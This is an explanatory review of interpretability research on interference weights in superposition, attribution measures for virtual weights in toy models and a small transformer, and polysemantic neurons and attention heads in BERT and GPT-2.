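The matrix A specifies how much each of 128 input features should contribute to each of 128 outputs, and v subtracts 0.1 from every output before the ReLU. The features form eight blocks of 16. Connections exist only within a block, where about 10% of the possible ones have a strength between 0 and 1 and the rest are zero. That leaves about 205 intended connections among 16,384 pairs. The trained model has to pass everything through 16 dimensions. It uses separate matrices to write and read, because WᵀW is always symmetric and A is not:

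h = W_down x

y′ = ReLU(W_up h + b), with virtual weights U = W_up W_down

In the trained model, the real and interference weights overlapped heavily in magnitude. A threshold low enough to keep the weaker real weights also keeps many interference weights, while a higher threshold loses real weights.

This result depends on when training stops. Olah and colleagues wanted the features to overlap, and they wanted two training runs to produce arrangements that were neither identical nor completely different. They could not maintain all of these conditions once training had converged. The toy model therefore shows that the problem can arise, but it is weak evidence about how common the problem is. Better evidence comes from a trained one-layer transformer, in which Turner and colleagues found both helpful and harmful weights at every size.

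### Cheaper ways to find the real weights

Olah and colleagues compared four quick measures of whether a weight is real. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for them. In the table, E means the average over all inputs, and [y′ > 0] is 1 when the output is active and 0 when it isn't.

The last two columns show the formulas applied to two made-up connections, P and Q. P has a weight of 0.9, and its source feature and output are active on the same 0.1% of inputs. Q has a weight of 0.2, and its source feature is active on 10% of inputs and its output on 50%, including all of that 10%. All activations have strength 1.

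| Measure | Formula | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | U | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Expected attribution | U · E[x · [y′ > 0]] | 0.0009 | 0.02 |
| Target-weighted attribution | U · E[y′x] / E[y′] | 0.9 | 0.04 |
| Frequency | share of inputs with both active | 0.001 | 0.1 |

Expected attribution gives higher scores to connections that often have an effect, so it ranks Q above P. The target-weighted version measures how much a connection matters when its output is active, so it ranks P, the rare but specific connection, first. Frequency does not depend on the connection's weight.

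To test the measures, Olah and colleagues counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. The results looked more promising when they scored each measure by the total loss increase (ΔL) of the weights it found, rather than by how many real weights it found. This seems the better standard, since missing a barely useful connection does little damage to an explanation.

Arora and colleagues tested their own method, Matryoshka attribution, on the same problem. It gives every weight a score. At each step of gradient descent, the method chooses a random number k and converts the scores into mask values between 0 and 1 that add up to k. It then multiplies each weight by its mask value, measures the loss and adjusts the scores to reduce it. Because k keeps changing, the scores settle into a ranking from which a researcher can take the top 10 weights or the top 1,000.

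The researchers rebuilt the second toy model, but left W_down at its random starting values and trained only W_up and the bias, because this reliably reproduced the overlap. Matryoshka attribution and Expected Gradients, which averages gradients at random points between an ablated network and the intact one, did far better than the four quick measures. A gradient-based method was best at finding the connections in A. Matryoshka attribution was best when the researchers kept only the highest-ranked weights and measured the loss. At some sizes, the selected weights even gave a lower loss than the full trained model, as one would expect if the discarded weights were harmful.

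That last test measures what Matryoshka attribution trains its scores to do, so it is less surprising that the method did best there. It is still a useful addition, because ΔL removes one weight at a time and can miss the effect of removing several together, as the cancelling pair shows. Scale remains a problem, since the toy model needed 16,384 scores and a large model would need one for each of its trillions of possible connections.

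### Which features occur together

The effect of a virtual weight can vary greatly with how often its two features are active at once. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of interference. In alternating interference, one feature is present and the network has to avoid representing the other as present too. In simultaneous interference, both are present and the network has to represent each at the correct strength. In the triangle, a ReLU removes all the alternating interference but leaves the simultaneous kind, so deleting an off-diagonal weight helps only when two or more features are active.

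If each feature is active independently with probability p, the chance of alternating interference is roughly proportional to p and the chance of simultaneous interference is proportional to p². When p is 1%, exactly one of two given features is active on 1.98% of inputs, and both are active on 0.01%. The benefit of storing a feature is also proportional to p, so Gurnee and colleagues conclude that simultaneous interference mostly determines how much superposition a model uses. They add that alternating interference is harder to remove without a ReLU. For example, the smoother GELU function turns −0.5 into about −0.15, while a ReLU turns it into zero.

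Features that never occur together can therefore have large accidental weights between them with almost no harm to the model's performance. Olah and colleagues trained another toy model with two sets of 100 features. Each input contained features from only one set. The weights between the sets varied more than those within them and included very large negative values. A circuit drawn from the largest weights could include connections between features that are never active on the same input.

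Interference can be useful when features tend to occur together. In the simplest case, two features share a single dimension and are always active together with equal strength. If each has a vector of length 1/√2, all four entries of U are 0.5. When both features have strength 1, each output receives 0.5 from its own feature and 0.5 from the other, which gives the correct total of 1. Removing one of the cross-connections would lower one output to 0.5, a squared error of 0.25.

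Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found the same effect with real text. They recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in each passage of Wikipedia text and trained a network to compress and rebuild these lists. The reconstruction of feature i before the ReLU is

‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + Σ(wᵢ · wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ

where f is 1 for a word that is present and 0 otherwise, w is a word's vector, and the sum runs over all the other words. The first term is the word's own signal and the second is interference. For "Beatles", the network's reconstruction was poor when the word appeared alone, but on 81% of the test passages that contained it, the other words made the reconstruction better. The band members' surnames benefited in a similar way. When related words occurred without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative bias kept the output from becoming active by mistake.

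Under the first definition, such a connection is interference, because the network's job is to copy words and the ideal weight from a surname to "Beatles" is zero. Under the second, which is based on loss, the connection is real because removing it makes the network worse. The loss definition is more useful for explaining this particular network, since an explanation without the connection would omit part of how the network recognises the word. But the connection is useful only because the network has fewer dimensions than features. In a smaller experiment with 12 features, the cross-connections disappeared as the number of dimensions approached 12.

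Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, makes helpful interference more likely. Storing features separately and relying on the ReLU requires a total squared weight roughly equal to the number of features. Arranging features by their correlations can reduce this total to roughly the number of dimensions. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, that is a drop from 10,000 to 1,000. One network can use both strategies. In a version with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues found that a linear readout was enough for the 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 others needed the ReLU.

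*Spectral Superposition* (2026) similarly distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, where features overlap because they are related. In its example, features for a hand game interfere with one another, as do features for a coin, but the two groups are at right angles to each other. It is still unclear how much of this applies to language models. The network in the word experiment only reconstructs lists of words, and Prieto and colleagues have not fully explained when each strategy takes over.

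### When the computation itself is shared

All the toy models so far pass information through shared dimensions and have a separate output for each result. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) study what happens when neurons share the calculation too. The task is to take m features, each present or absent, and report for every pair whether both are present.

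The obvious solution uses one neuron for each pair of features to compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. With 1,000 features, this takes 499,500 neurons, all of them monosemantic. Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, so that it becomes active when any two of them are present. To detect whether features A and B are both present, a later layer averages the neurons that receive both.

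Suppose ten neurons receive both A and B, and one of them also receives C. If B and C are present without A, that one neuron outputs 1 and the other nine output 0. The average is 0.1, which is close to the correct answer of 0. If A and B are both present, all ten are active and the average is at least 1. As long as few features are present at once, this method needs far fewer neurons than there are pairs of features, and for large m it needs fewer neurons than there are features. It works even if the inputs are in superposition.

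Small errors like the 0.1 could grow exponentially over many layers, so Hänni and colleagues add layers that push values back towards 0 or 1. With these layers, a network of width d can carry out a many-layered logical calculation about d^1.5 steps wide, ignoring logarithmic factors. The output of GPT-2 small barely changes when researchers make small changes to its activations, which is weak evidence that it corrects errors in a similar way.

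*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) notes that a network that computes in superposition must have polysemantic neurons. In the pair-checking network, this makes it hard to sort the weights into real and accidental ones. The weight from C to the shared neuron is a useful part of the circuits that detect A with C and B with C, but it interferes with the circuit that detects A with B and causes an error there.

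Olah and colleagues describe a related problem. Suppose a network stores two features as opposite directions in one dimension and has to double both. A single weight of 2 doubles both features. Adding up each circuit's weight of 2 would give 4, so a method that splits each weight into a sum of contributions from different circuits would give the wrong answer in this case.

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a linear readout can usually detect every pair of features from a wide enough layer with random, untrained weights. A researcher may therefore be able to read a feature from a network that doesn't use it. The proofs apply to very large networks with binary features, few of which are active at once, and we don't yet know how closely real networks fit those conditions. Hänni and colleagues also say their way of looking at the computation "could turn out to be thoroughly confused".

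### Can safety research ignore interference weights?

Interference weights affect a network's output even though they serve no purpose. Olah and colleagues still think that research on alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) should mostly study the real weights. This makes sense if the main danger is a harmful strategy learned in training, since such a strategy should depend on weights that training reinforced. Olah and colleagues are not fully convinced of this claim and say it needs serious scrutiny, but they are more confident of the weaker claim that interference weights matter much less than real ones for alignment.

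The best reason for doubt is that interference may help explain adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that cause a network to make a mistake. For example, a classifier might label a photograph of a truck as a car after someone slightly alters the pixels.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, explain how an attacker could exploit interference between features. Suppose 400 features each have a dot product of 0.1 with a target feature. Raising each of them by 0.025 adds only 0.0025 to the target per feature, but the total is 1, as if the target were fully active. On ordinary inputs, the network can suppress interference with a small negative bias, because few features are active and their effects don't line up. An attacker can choose changes that all push the target in the same direction, and can repeat this at every layer.

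Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on toy models with 100 features in 20 dimensions. The models' vulnerability to adversarial examples rose with superposition, except for a dip when features formed opposite pairs. Training models on adversarial examples made them more robust and reduced superposition. In ResNet18, an image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether adversarial training reduces superposition, and only indirectly. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust versions more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition.

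The second result could also mean that superposition falls because the model drops fragile features, whether or not attackers were exploiting interference. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, trained similar toy models on 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, which a small attack could wipe out. Adversarial training made the models drop exactly the 70 weak features. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, so the design may partly explain why the split was so clean.

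Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, provide more direct evidence by predicting the attacks themselves. They trained small networks to name the class with the most evidence in the input, after compressing the input into fewer dimensions than there were classes. To push the answer from class j to class k, the best attack changes the evidence for every class i in proportion to

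wᵢ · (wₖ − wⱼ)

where w is a class's vector. If the vectors were at right angles, the attack would change only the evidence for j and k. With superposition it changes the evidence for unrelated classes too. Attacks found by a standard search closely matched this prediction, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When each class had its own dimension, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

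The match was weaker in image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues compared an attack's effect on the unrelated classes with the effect predicted from interference between class vectors. In a ten-class classifier, the correlation was 0.89 when they squeezed the last layer into two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, mostly by acting directly on the original and target classes. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial vulnerability but may not be necessary for it.

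These experiments suggest that ignoring interference weights is risky in some kinds of safety work. A circuit made only of real weights may describe a model's behaviour on ordinary inputs well, but it would be poor evidence that no input can trigger a dangerous behaviour, because an attacker can use any connection in the network, including those that training never selected.

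## How many of a trained language model's connections are interference?

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* estimates that about half of the connections between the model's parts improve its predictions. The rest do nothing or make the predictions slightly worse, so they are interference weights under the loss-based definition. This proportion is less meaningful than it seems, because most weights have very small effects. Turner, Wu and Batson removed 70% of the connections with almost no harm to the model's predictions, but the remaining 30% were still far too many for a person to read.

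### From 2.9 million parameters to 331 million connections

Researchers can check the weights of a toy model against the circuit they trained it to copy. Nobody knows the correct circuit for predicting text, so Turner and colleagues used a language model small enough for them to measure what individual connections do. It is a one-layer transformer with four attention heads, an MLP with 1,024 neurons, and a residual stream with 256 dimensions. It has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, reads up to 1,024 tokens at a time, and learned from English text and computer code.

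The inputs and outputs of such a small model are easy to interpret because they are tokens. Only the MLP neurons need translating, so Turner and colleagues trained a transcoder, an added network that imitates the MLP with 4,096 sparsely active features. They then calculated the virtual weights between the inputs, features and outputs. These weights are exact because the model does not normalise its residual stream. Most transformers rescale the stream by an amount that depends on the input, which makes the effect of a virtual weight vary with context.

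The 5,120 inputs consist of 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions in the text. These numbers determine how many weights there are of each type.

| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Input to output token, directly | 21.0 million |
| Input to transcoder feature, directly | 21.0 million |
| Transcoder feature to output token | 16.8 million |
| Input to output token, through four attention heads | 83.9 million |
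| Input to transcoder feature, through four attention heads | 83.9 million |
| Pairs of inputs, which determine where the four heads attend | 104.9 million |

The expanded version of the model has about 331 million weights, compared with 2.9 million parameters in the original. It makes the same predictions as the original once the researchers add the transcoder's errors back in. Even the direct path from one token to the next has weight superposition, because only 2.1 million numbers determine its 16.8 million token-to-token weights.

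### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues measured two properties of each weight. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's output, for better or worse. Helpfulness is how much it improves the predictions.

Both use nats, the unit of the model's loss. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. When the loss increases by 0.1 nats, the model gives the correct token about 10% less probability on a typical prediction.

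Effectiveness is an estimate of the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without the weight:

effectiveness = ½ E[Varₚ(a)]

Here a is the list of amounts that the weight adds to the logits, Varₚ is the variance of those amounts under the model's output probabilities, and E is the average over the training text. The formula uses variance because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. For a weight w that affects only one output token, it becomes

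effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² p(1 − p)]

where s is the activation of the weight's source and p is the probability of the output token. If the output token is almost impossible in context, p is close to zero and even a large weight has little effect.

Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when researchers remove the weight, the same quantity as ΔL in the toy models. For a weight to one output token, it is

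helpfulness = E[log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw · n]

where n is 1 if that token comes next and 0 if it doesn't. A positive weight takes probability away from every other token, so it has to raise the right token often enough to make up for the times when it raises the wrong one.

The next table applies both formulas to three invented weights from the same input token. The values are averages over the places where that token occurs.

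| Weight | Probability of output token | How often it comes next | Effectiveness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 0.08 | 0.065 |
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 0.08 | −0.035 |
| 3 | 0.001% | never | 0.000045 | −0.0000095 |

The first two weights are equally effective, but the second is harmful because the model overestimates how often its token comes next. The third weight is three times as large as the others and almost 1,800 times less effective. It is also harmful, but so slightly that training exerts almost no pressure to correct it.

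Turner and colleagues estimated effectiveness for every weight in a single pass over about 537 million tokens. Estimating helpfulness takes far more data, because a typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others, and its average effect is tiny compared with the variation across tokens. They therefore measured helpfulness only for their worked examples and for random samples of weights.

### When large weights mislead

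The word ACETYLCHOLINE appears in capitals because the training text includes some academic titles. Three paths contribute to the model's prediction of "E" after "IN", and each gives its highest score to a wrong token, which is "Mrs" for the direct path, "ely" for the attention path and "ATION" for the MLP path. The model can still predict "E" because all three paths give it a fairly high score.

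The accidental weight from "IN" to "utions" is the largest on the direct path, but it is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN" because other paths keep "utions" very unlikely. When Turner and colleagues ranked the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" dropped down the list, "T" came first, and "E" rose to second. "T" follows "IN" more often than "E" does. The other top weights also promoted plausible endings in capitals.

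This is the most convincing example in the study because both ends of the connection are tokens, so there are no learned features that the researchers could have misunderstood. A count of the training text also confirms that the connection never helps.

Large weights are sometimes the useful ones, though. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights promote the East Asian full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Its strongest negative weights suppress tokens in the Latin alphabet, such as "European". These weights are helpful, and ranking them by effectiveness instead of size hardly changes their order.

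A feature for the ends of words in French and other European languages falls between these cases. Its largest weights promote Arabic script, which is unhelpful. Ranking by effectiveness moves those weights down, but some of the most harmful weights remain mixed in with helpful ones near the top. Effectiveness can't separate the two because it doesn't measure whether a change helps or hurts.

The weights can also suggest the wrong mechanism. Another feature is active on newlines in blocks of code that list declarations. Its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text, and its weight from the newline token is small, which makes it look as if the feature mostly tracks position. However, position also reaches the feature through attention, and that contribution almost cancels the direct one. Together they never provide more than about 30% of the input the feature needs to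 become active.

Turner and colleagues found that the feature depends on attention to earlier code tokens such as "public". Newlines and other whitespace tokens receive similar amounts of this input, but the others also have negative direct weights to the feature. These weights mostly keep it off, so it activates strongly only on newlines. The effectiveness ranking puts these negative weights near the top. The large position weights have real effects but are misleading here, because a reader has to add up two paths to see that they cancel.

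### How many connections can a reader ignore?

To see how many weights the model needs, Turner and colleagues removed them in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text they had kept out of training.

| Weights removed | Weights left | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.00015 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 |

Removing the smallest weights first did much more damage at every stage. But even in the last row, about 17 times as many weights remain as the original model has parameters. With only 1% of the virtual weights, roughly as many as the original model's parameters, the model performed much worse.

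Effectiveness might be a poor way to choose which weights to keep, so Turner and colleagues also estimated how many weights are helpful. They measured the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly chosen weights on a billion tokens. Averaged over those tokens, 47.6% of the weights improved the model's predictions, 12.7% had no effect and about 40% made the predictions worse. For the whole model, that would mean about 158 million helpful connections. Many of the averages were too close to zero for their sign to be certain, but tens of percent were still clearly helpful after the researchers excluded those weights.

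A virtual weight can count as "helpful" here while making no practical difference, because with a billion tokens of data a statistical test can detect very small effects. The whole model reduces the loss by 4.94 nats compared with guessing every token at random. Divided equally among the virtual weights, that is about 15 billionths of a nat each.

The total benefit is a better guide than the number of helpful weights. In the sample, the combined benefit of the helpful weights was about 13 times the combined harm of the harmful ones. The most helpful 2.43% of sampled weights provided 90% of the benefit, and the most helpful 13.6% provided 99%. In the full model, 2.43% would be about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model.

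That estimate is encouraging but uncertain. Fewer than 200 of the sampled weights accounted for the 90%, so a different sample could give a noticeably different figure. The estimate also comes from removing weights one at a time, like ΔL in the toy models, so it doesn't show how well a model with only those 8 million weights would work.

In a separate sample of 1,111 weights, chosen to include more of the extremes, the least effective weights hardly helped or harmed, those in the middle were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. For each type of connection in the first table, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. A circuit built only from the weights with the strongest effects is therefore fairly safe from interference in this model, but it leaves out the many weaker connections that also contribute.

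### Why better filtering may not be enough

Turner and colleagues conclude that removing interference weights is necessary but not sufficient for reading a model's global circuits. Even a perfect measure of helpfulness would leave tens of millions of connections that each help a little. They suspect that no other way of scoring individual weights would do much better, and that the real problem is the list of tokens and features.

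The number of connections a model needs depends on how it is described. Suppose 500 tokens end words, 1,000 tokens begin them, and the model has learned that word beginnings tend to follow word endings. Described token by token, this rule takes 500,000 weights. With one feature for "end of word" and another for "beginning of word", it takes 1,501 connections: 500 into the first feature, one between the two, and 1,000 out of the second. Filtering out interference can't turn the first description into the second, because all 500,000 weights are helpful.

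This is a plausible explanation, but Turner and colleagues have not found such a description for their model. Their pessimism about filtering is also based on scoring weights individually. Arora and colleagues' learned masks select weights by how well they work together, and could find a smaller set. In the toy model, these masks came close to a perfect ranking by ΔL, but this transformer has about 20,000 times as many virtual weights, so it is unclear how much of the advantage would carry over.

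The exact percentages probably depend on details of this model. Turner and colleagues trained it on about 98 million tokens, and the loss was still falling when they stopped. More training might correct some of the harmful weights, but the weight superposition would remain. Some of the transcoder's features are also polysemantic, and the attention heads probably are as well, so less polysemantic parts might need fewer connections.

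A model with many layers also has longer paths and many more pairs of features, and normalisation makes the effect of a virtual weight depend on context. There is still good reason to expect interference in larger models. The small transformer has 16 vocabulary tokens per dimension of its residual stream. Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, has about 31, based on the figures of more than 128,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions given in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025).

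### Unused connections in larger models

Researchers can check whether two features are ever active together, even in a large model. Ameisen and colleagues took 1,000 features active on addition problems in an 18-layer research model, calculated all their virtual weights to and from other features, and looked for pairs that were active together in about 150 million tokens of text.

Most of the smallest weights connected features that were never active together. More surprisingly, a significant proportion of the largest positive weights, those in the top 0.0001%, did too. Turner and colleagues describe this as a finding about Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, but the original analysis reports it for the 18-layer model.

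These results suggest interference but don't prove it, because the features might be active together in rare text outside the sample. Negative weights are even harder to judge. If a strong negative weight stops the second feature from becoming active, the two features will never be active together even though the connection works.

Ameisen and colleagues got readable global weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku by limiting the subject to addition. They ran the model on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 connect to features for sums ending in 5. This works because it excludes the millions of features unrelated to addition. Outside such narrow subjects, they found most global connections hard to understand, partly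 because of interference and partly because virtual weights leave out effects that pass through attention.

### Correcting weights with activation statistics

For broader subjects, Ameisen and colleagues multiplied each virtual weight by a measure of how its two features activate together. This gave two scores, expected residual attribution (ERA) and target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), which Olah and colleagues later tested in toy models. TWERA gives more importance to cases where the second feature is strongly active, because weak activations are often polysemantic.

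*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) likewise measures interference from both the features' directions and their use in the data. In the 18-layer model, TWERA gave better results for a feature that promotes the names of games. Many of this feature's largest virtual weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games. The TWERA ranking removed many of these connections and kept the one to a feature for Ultimate frisbee.

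TWERA removes interference, but it can also rank weak connections highly. Ameisen and colleagues found that many extremely small virtual weights had high TWERA scores because their features were so often active together. A high score can therefore reflect a correlation in the text more than a strong connection in the model. *Circuit Insights* (2025) similarly objects that the scores depend on the dataset, which makes them less reliable as a description of the weights.

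ERA and TWERA also handle inhibition badly, because they count only places where the feature is active. Suppose a feature becomes active when its input reaches 1. Attention provides 1.5, and a whitespace token has a weight of −1 to the feature, so the total is 0.5 and the feature stays off. Neither score includes this effect. Turner and colleagues instead calculate what would happen without the weight. The input would be 1.5 and the feature would become active, so the weight has a large effect. Their measure could therefore identify the inhibition in the newline feature. For most other weights it gave results close to a version of ERA, and the researchers think a better set of features would help more than a better score.

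A later experiment tested whether TWERA helps predict what features do. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that are both active on the word "green" and seem almost identical from the text that activates them. TWERA connects one to features for colour codes in software and the other to features for naming colours. When researchers asked the model for the colour of grass, suppressing the colour-naming feature changed the answer from green to red, while suppressing the colour-code feature had no effect. When they asked for the colour code for green, suppressing the colour-code feature did change the answer.

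The researchers then made ten groups of three to five similar features, in which only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt. They asked another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to be that one. A score of 0 means the correct feature always came first, and random guessing would average 0.5. Opus scored 0.446 when it saw the text that activated each feature and the tokens the feature promoted, and 0.355 when it also saw the connections with the highest TWERA scores. The connections seem to contain some information about what a feature causes. But there were only ten groups and the score was still fairly close to chance, so TWERA is more useful for suggesting which features to test than for replacing the test.

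## Does a neuron or attention head do the same job on all inputs?

A neuron or attention head often does different jobs on different inputs. Researchers usually work out its job from one kind of text, so a label like "name mover head" can be accurate for that text but misleading as a general description of what the head does.

### One neuron, three meanings

A common way to interpret a neuron is to collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they share. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tried this on Google's language model BERT. They ran about 625,000 sentences through the model and studied its final layer, where each sentence becomes a vector of 768 numbers, one for each neuron. The sentences came from four collections: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages used for question answering, other Wikipedia text, and novels.

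On the Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to detect questions about the meaning of songs. On the question-answering passages, the sentences that activated it most began with dates, such as "On 16 June 2006". In the novels, the top sentences described people taking things out of a coat, a pocket or a briefcase. Each pattern looked convincing until the researchers tried another collection. They found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections.

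Polysemanticity could explain this, since the top sentences for a neuron that responds to songs, dates and pockets will feature whichever of these a collection contains. But Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested random directions in the 768-dimensional space. There is no reason to think BERT uses these for anything in particular. Annotators agreed that the top ten sentences had a pattern for 80% of the neurons and 82% of the random directions, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences. A pattern in a neuron's top sentences is therefore very weak evidence that the neuron has a specific job.

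Their main explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along a direction are often neighbours that share a pattern, even if the direction doesn't detect that pattern. Similarly, the ten northernmost houses in a country will often be in the same village, but latitude isn't a detector of that village, and the northernmost houses in another country would be in a different one. The four collections also occupy different regions of the space, so the same direction can show a different pattern in each. A simple classifier could usually tell from a sentence's vector which collection it came from.

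The measurements support this explanation only modestly. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the distances among a direction's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap averaged only 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without one. The results also depended partly on how readily people saw patterns, as one annotator found them in 56% of the directions they examined and another in 92%.

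Some directions did keep a consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from group to group. It did for between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single dataset, and for 1.9% in all four datasets, which is still far more than chance would produce. The illusion is a reason to test an interpretation on several datasets, as the researchers recommend, but not to conclude that directions never mean anything.

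### Attention heads with several jobs

Attention heads can also do different jobs on different inputs, and ablation gives better evidence of this than top-activating examples do. In a 2023 experiment on a four-layer transformer without MLPs, one head seemed to do different things in different parts of a prompt. Sometimes it performed induction, attending to the token after an earlier copy of the current one. Elsewhere it attended to the previous few tokens, or from an indented line of code to an earlier line with more indentation.

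The researchers wrote prompts for each behaviour and disabled the head's attention pattern only at the position where that behaviour should matter. This cut the share of prompts on which the model ranked the right token first from 93% to 25% for induction, from 100% to 4% for indentation, and from 100% to 80% for attention to previous tokens. Disabling the pattern at other positions had little effect, so the results link each behaviour to a particular use.

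Successor heads, another early example, promote the next item in a sequence, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday". Researchers found them in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. A successor head in Pythia, a family of open research models, also completes acronyms, copies earlier tokens and compares numbers.

To estimate how common such heads are, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, examined all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. They trained sparse autoencoders to find features in the output of each attention layer. Each feature's vector has a separate slice for every head in the layer, and the length of a slice shows how strongly that head writes the feature:

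head's share = length of its slice / total length of all the slices

If one head's slice has length 3, another's has length 1 and the rest are zero, the first head's share is 75%. For each head, Krzyzanowski looked at the ten features with the highest shares. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads do at least two tasks.

This estimate is rough because it depends on one person's judgement of which features are related, and Kissane and colleagues warn that some patterns may be invisible in a sample of ten features. A head that tracks a very abstract property could look as if it had ten unrelated jobs. The estimate could also be wrong in the other direction, because an eleventh feature might reveal another job in one of the 14 candidates.

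The researchers checked one case without using the learned features. Head 10.2 (layer 10, head 2, counting from zero) seemed both to copy digits from earlier in the text, as in "Image 2/8... Image 5/8", and to predict the random-looking characters at the end of web addresses. They made a set of prompts for each task and ablated the heads in layer 10 one at a time. On both tasks, ablating head 10.2 raised the average loss more than ablating any other head in the layer.

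That result confirms that the head contributes to both, but it doesn't show how. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that ablation can show that a head is important without showing which function it serves. Someone who tested head 10.2 only on digits might call it a digit-copying head, and the ablation result would seem to confirm the label.

### Explaining one head on all kinds of text

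One response is to study a head on ordinary text from the start, as *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) did for head 10.7 of GPT-2 small. This head is one of the negative name mover heads in the IOI circuit, which seem to make the right answer less likely.

McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 does something more general, which they call copy suppression. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" because the word has already appeared. Head 10.7 then attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely. On IOI sentences, the name that other heads are copying is the correct answer, so lowering its logit makes the prediction worse.

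The 5% of predictions that the head improved most accounted for half of its total benefit. In 80% of a sample of these predictions, the model was predicting a token that had appeared earlier in the text, and the head attended to that token and suppressed it.

They then found the same operation in the head's weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2 small's vocabulary, the token is among the ten the head suppresses most when it attends only to that token. When the model is predicting a token, the weights direct the head's attention to that token more strongly than to any other in the vocabulary in 95.7% of cases. These calculations don't depend on a choice of prompts, but they assume simpler inputs than the head receives in practice.

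Finally, McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except copy suppression. They restricted it in two ways:

- From each token it attends to, the head may only lower that token's own logit.
- The head may only use the 5% of earlier tokens that the model is predicting most strongly at that point.

They compared the result with removing the head's direct effect altogether:

effect explained = 1 − (KL with only copy suppression / KL with the head's direct effect removed)

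Both KL divergences are averages over OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. For example, if removing the head gives a divergence of 0.01 and keeping only copy suppression gives 0.00231, copy suppression would explain 76.9% of the effect, which is the reported figure. Copy suppression explained 88.1% on the 1% of predictions where the head mattered most.

The first restriction alone preserved 81.1% of the effect and the second alone preserved 95.2%. The second restriction is loose, since it still lets the head use 50 tokens in a text of 1,000, so its result is less impressive than it sounds. McDougall and colleagues say they can't explain exactly when copy suppression happens or how strong it will be. The remaining 23.1% might come from other jobs, or from copy suppression that their description doesn't fully capture.

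Even so, this result is much stronger than a label from a narrow task, because it specifies the head's job and measures how much of the head's effect on ordinary text that job accounts for. It is compatible with the estimate for GPT-2 small as a whole, since finding that one head has a main job is only weak evidence about the other 143.

### Several jobs, or one general operation?

Copy suppression also suggests that a head may seem polysemantic only because researchers describe it in terms of several tasks. Head 10.7 has one effect on names in IOI sentences and another on repeated random sequences, where it suppresses the token that induction would predict. McDougall and colleagues found that it ranked first among GPT-2 small's heads on measures of both effects, as one would expect if both come from copy suppression.

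The description also predicts the result of an experiment it wasn't based on. If the name mover heads stop predicting a name, head 10.7 should have less to suppress. When McDougall and colleagues ablated the name mover heads on IOI sentences, head 10.7 and another negative head accounted for 39% of the compensation by later heads. The head's contribution to the task changed, but its operation stayed much the same. The description doesn't fit perfectly, because further tests showed that these heads also respond to information other than the predicted name.

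The same observations can support describing a head as general or as polysemantic. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) searched recent language models, including EuroLLM, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, for heads that connect related words across sentences. Some heads served different relations, languages and grammatical problems. The paper calls this a generalisation of capability, but someone using Kissane and colleagues' method might count the same heads as polysemantic. The paper leaves a detailed study of the question for later.

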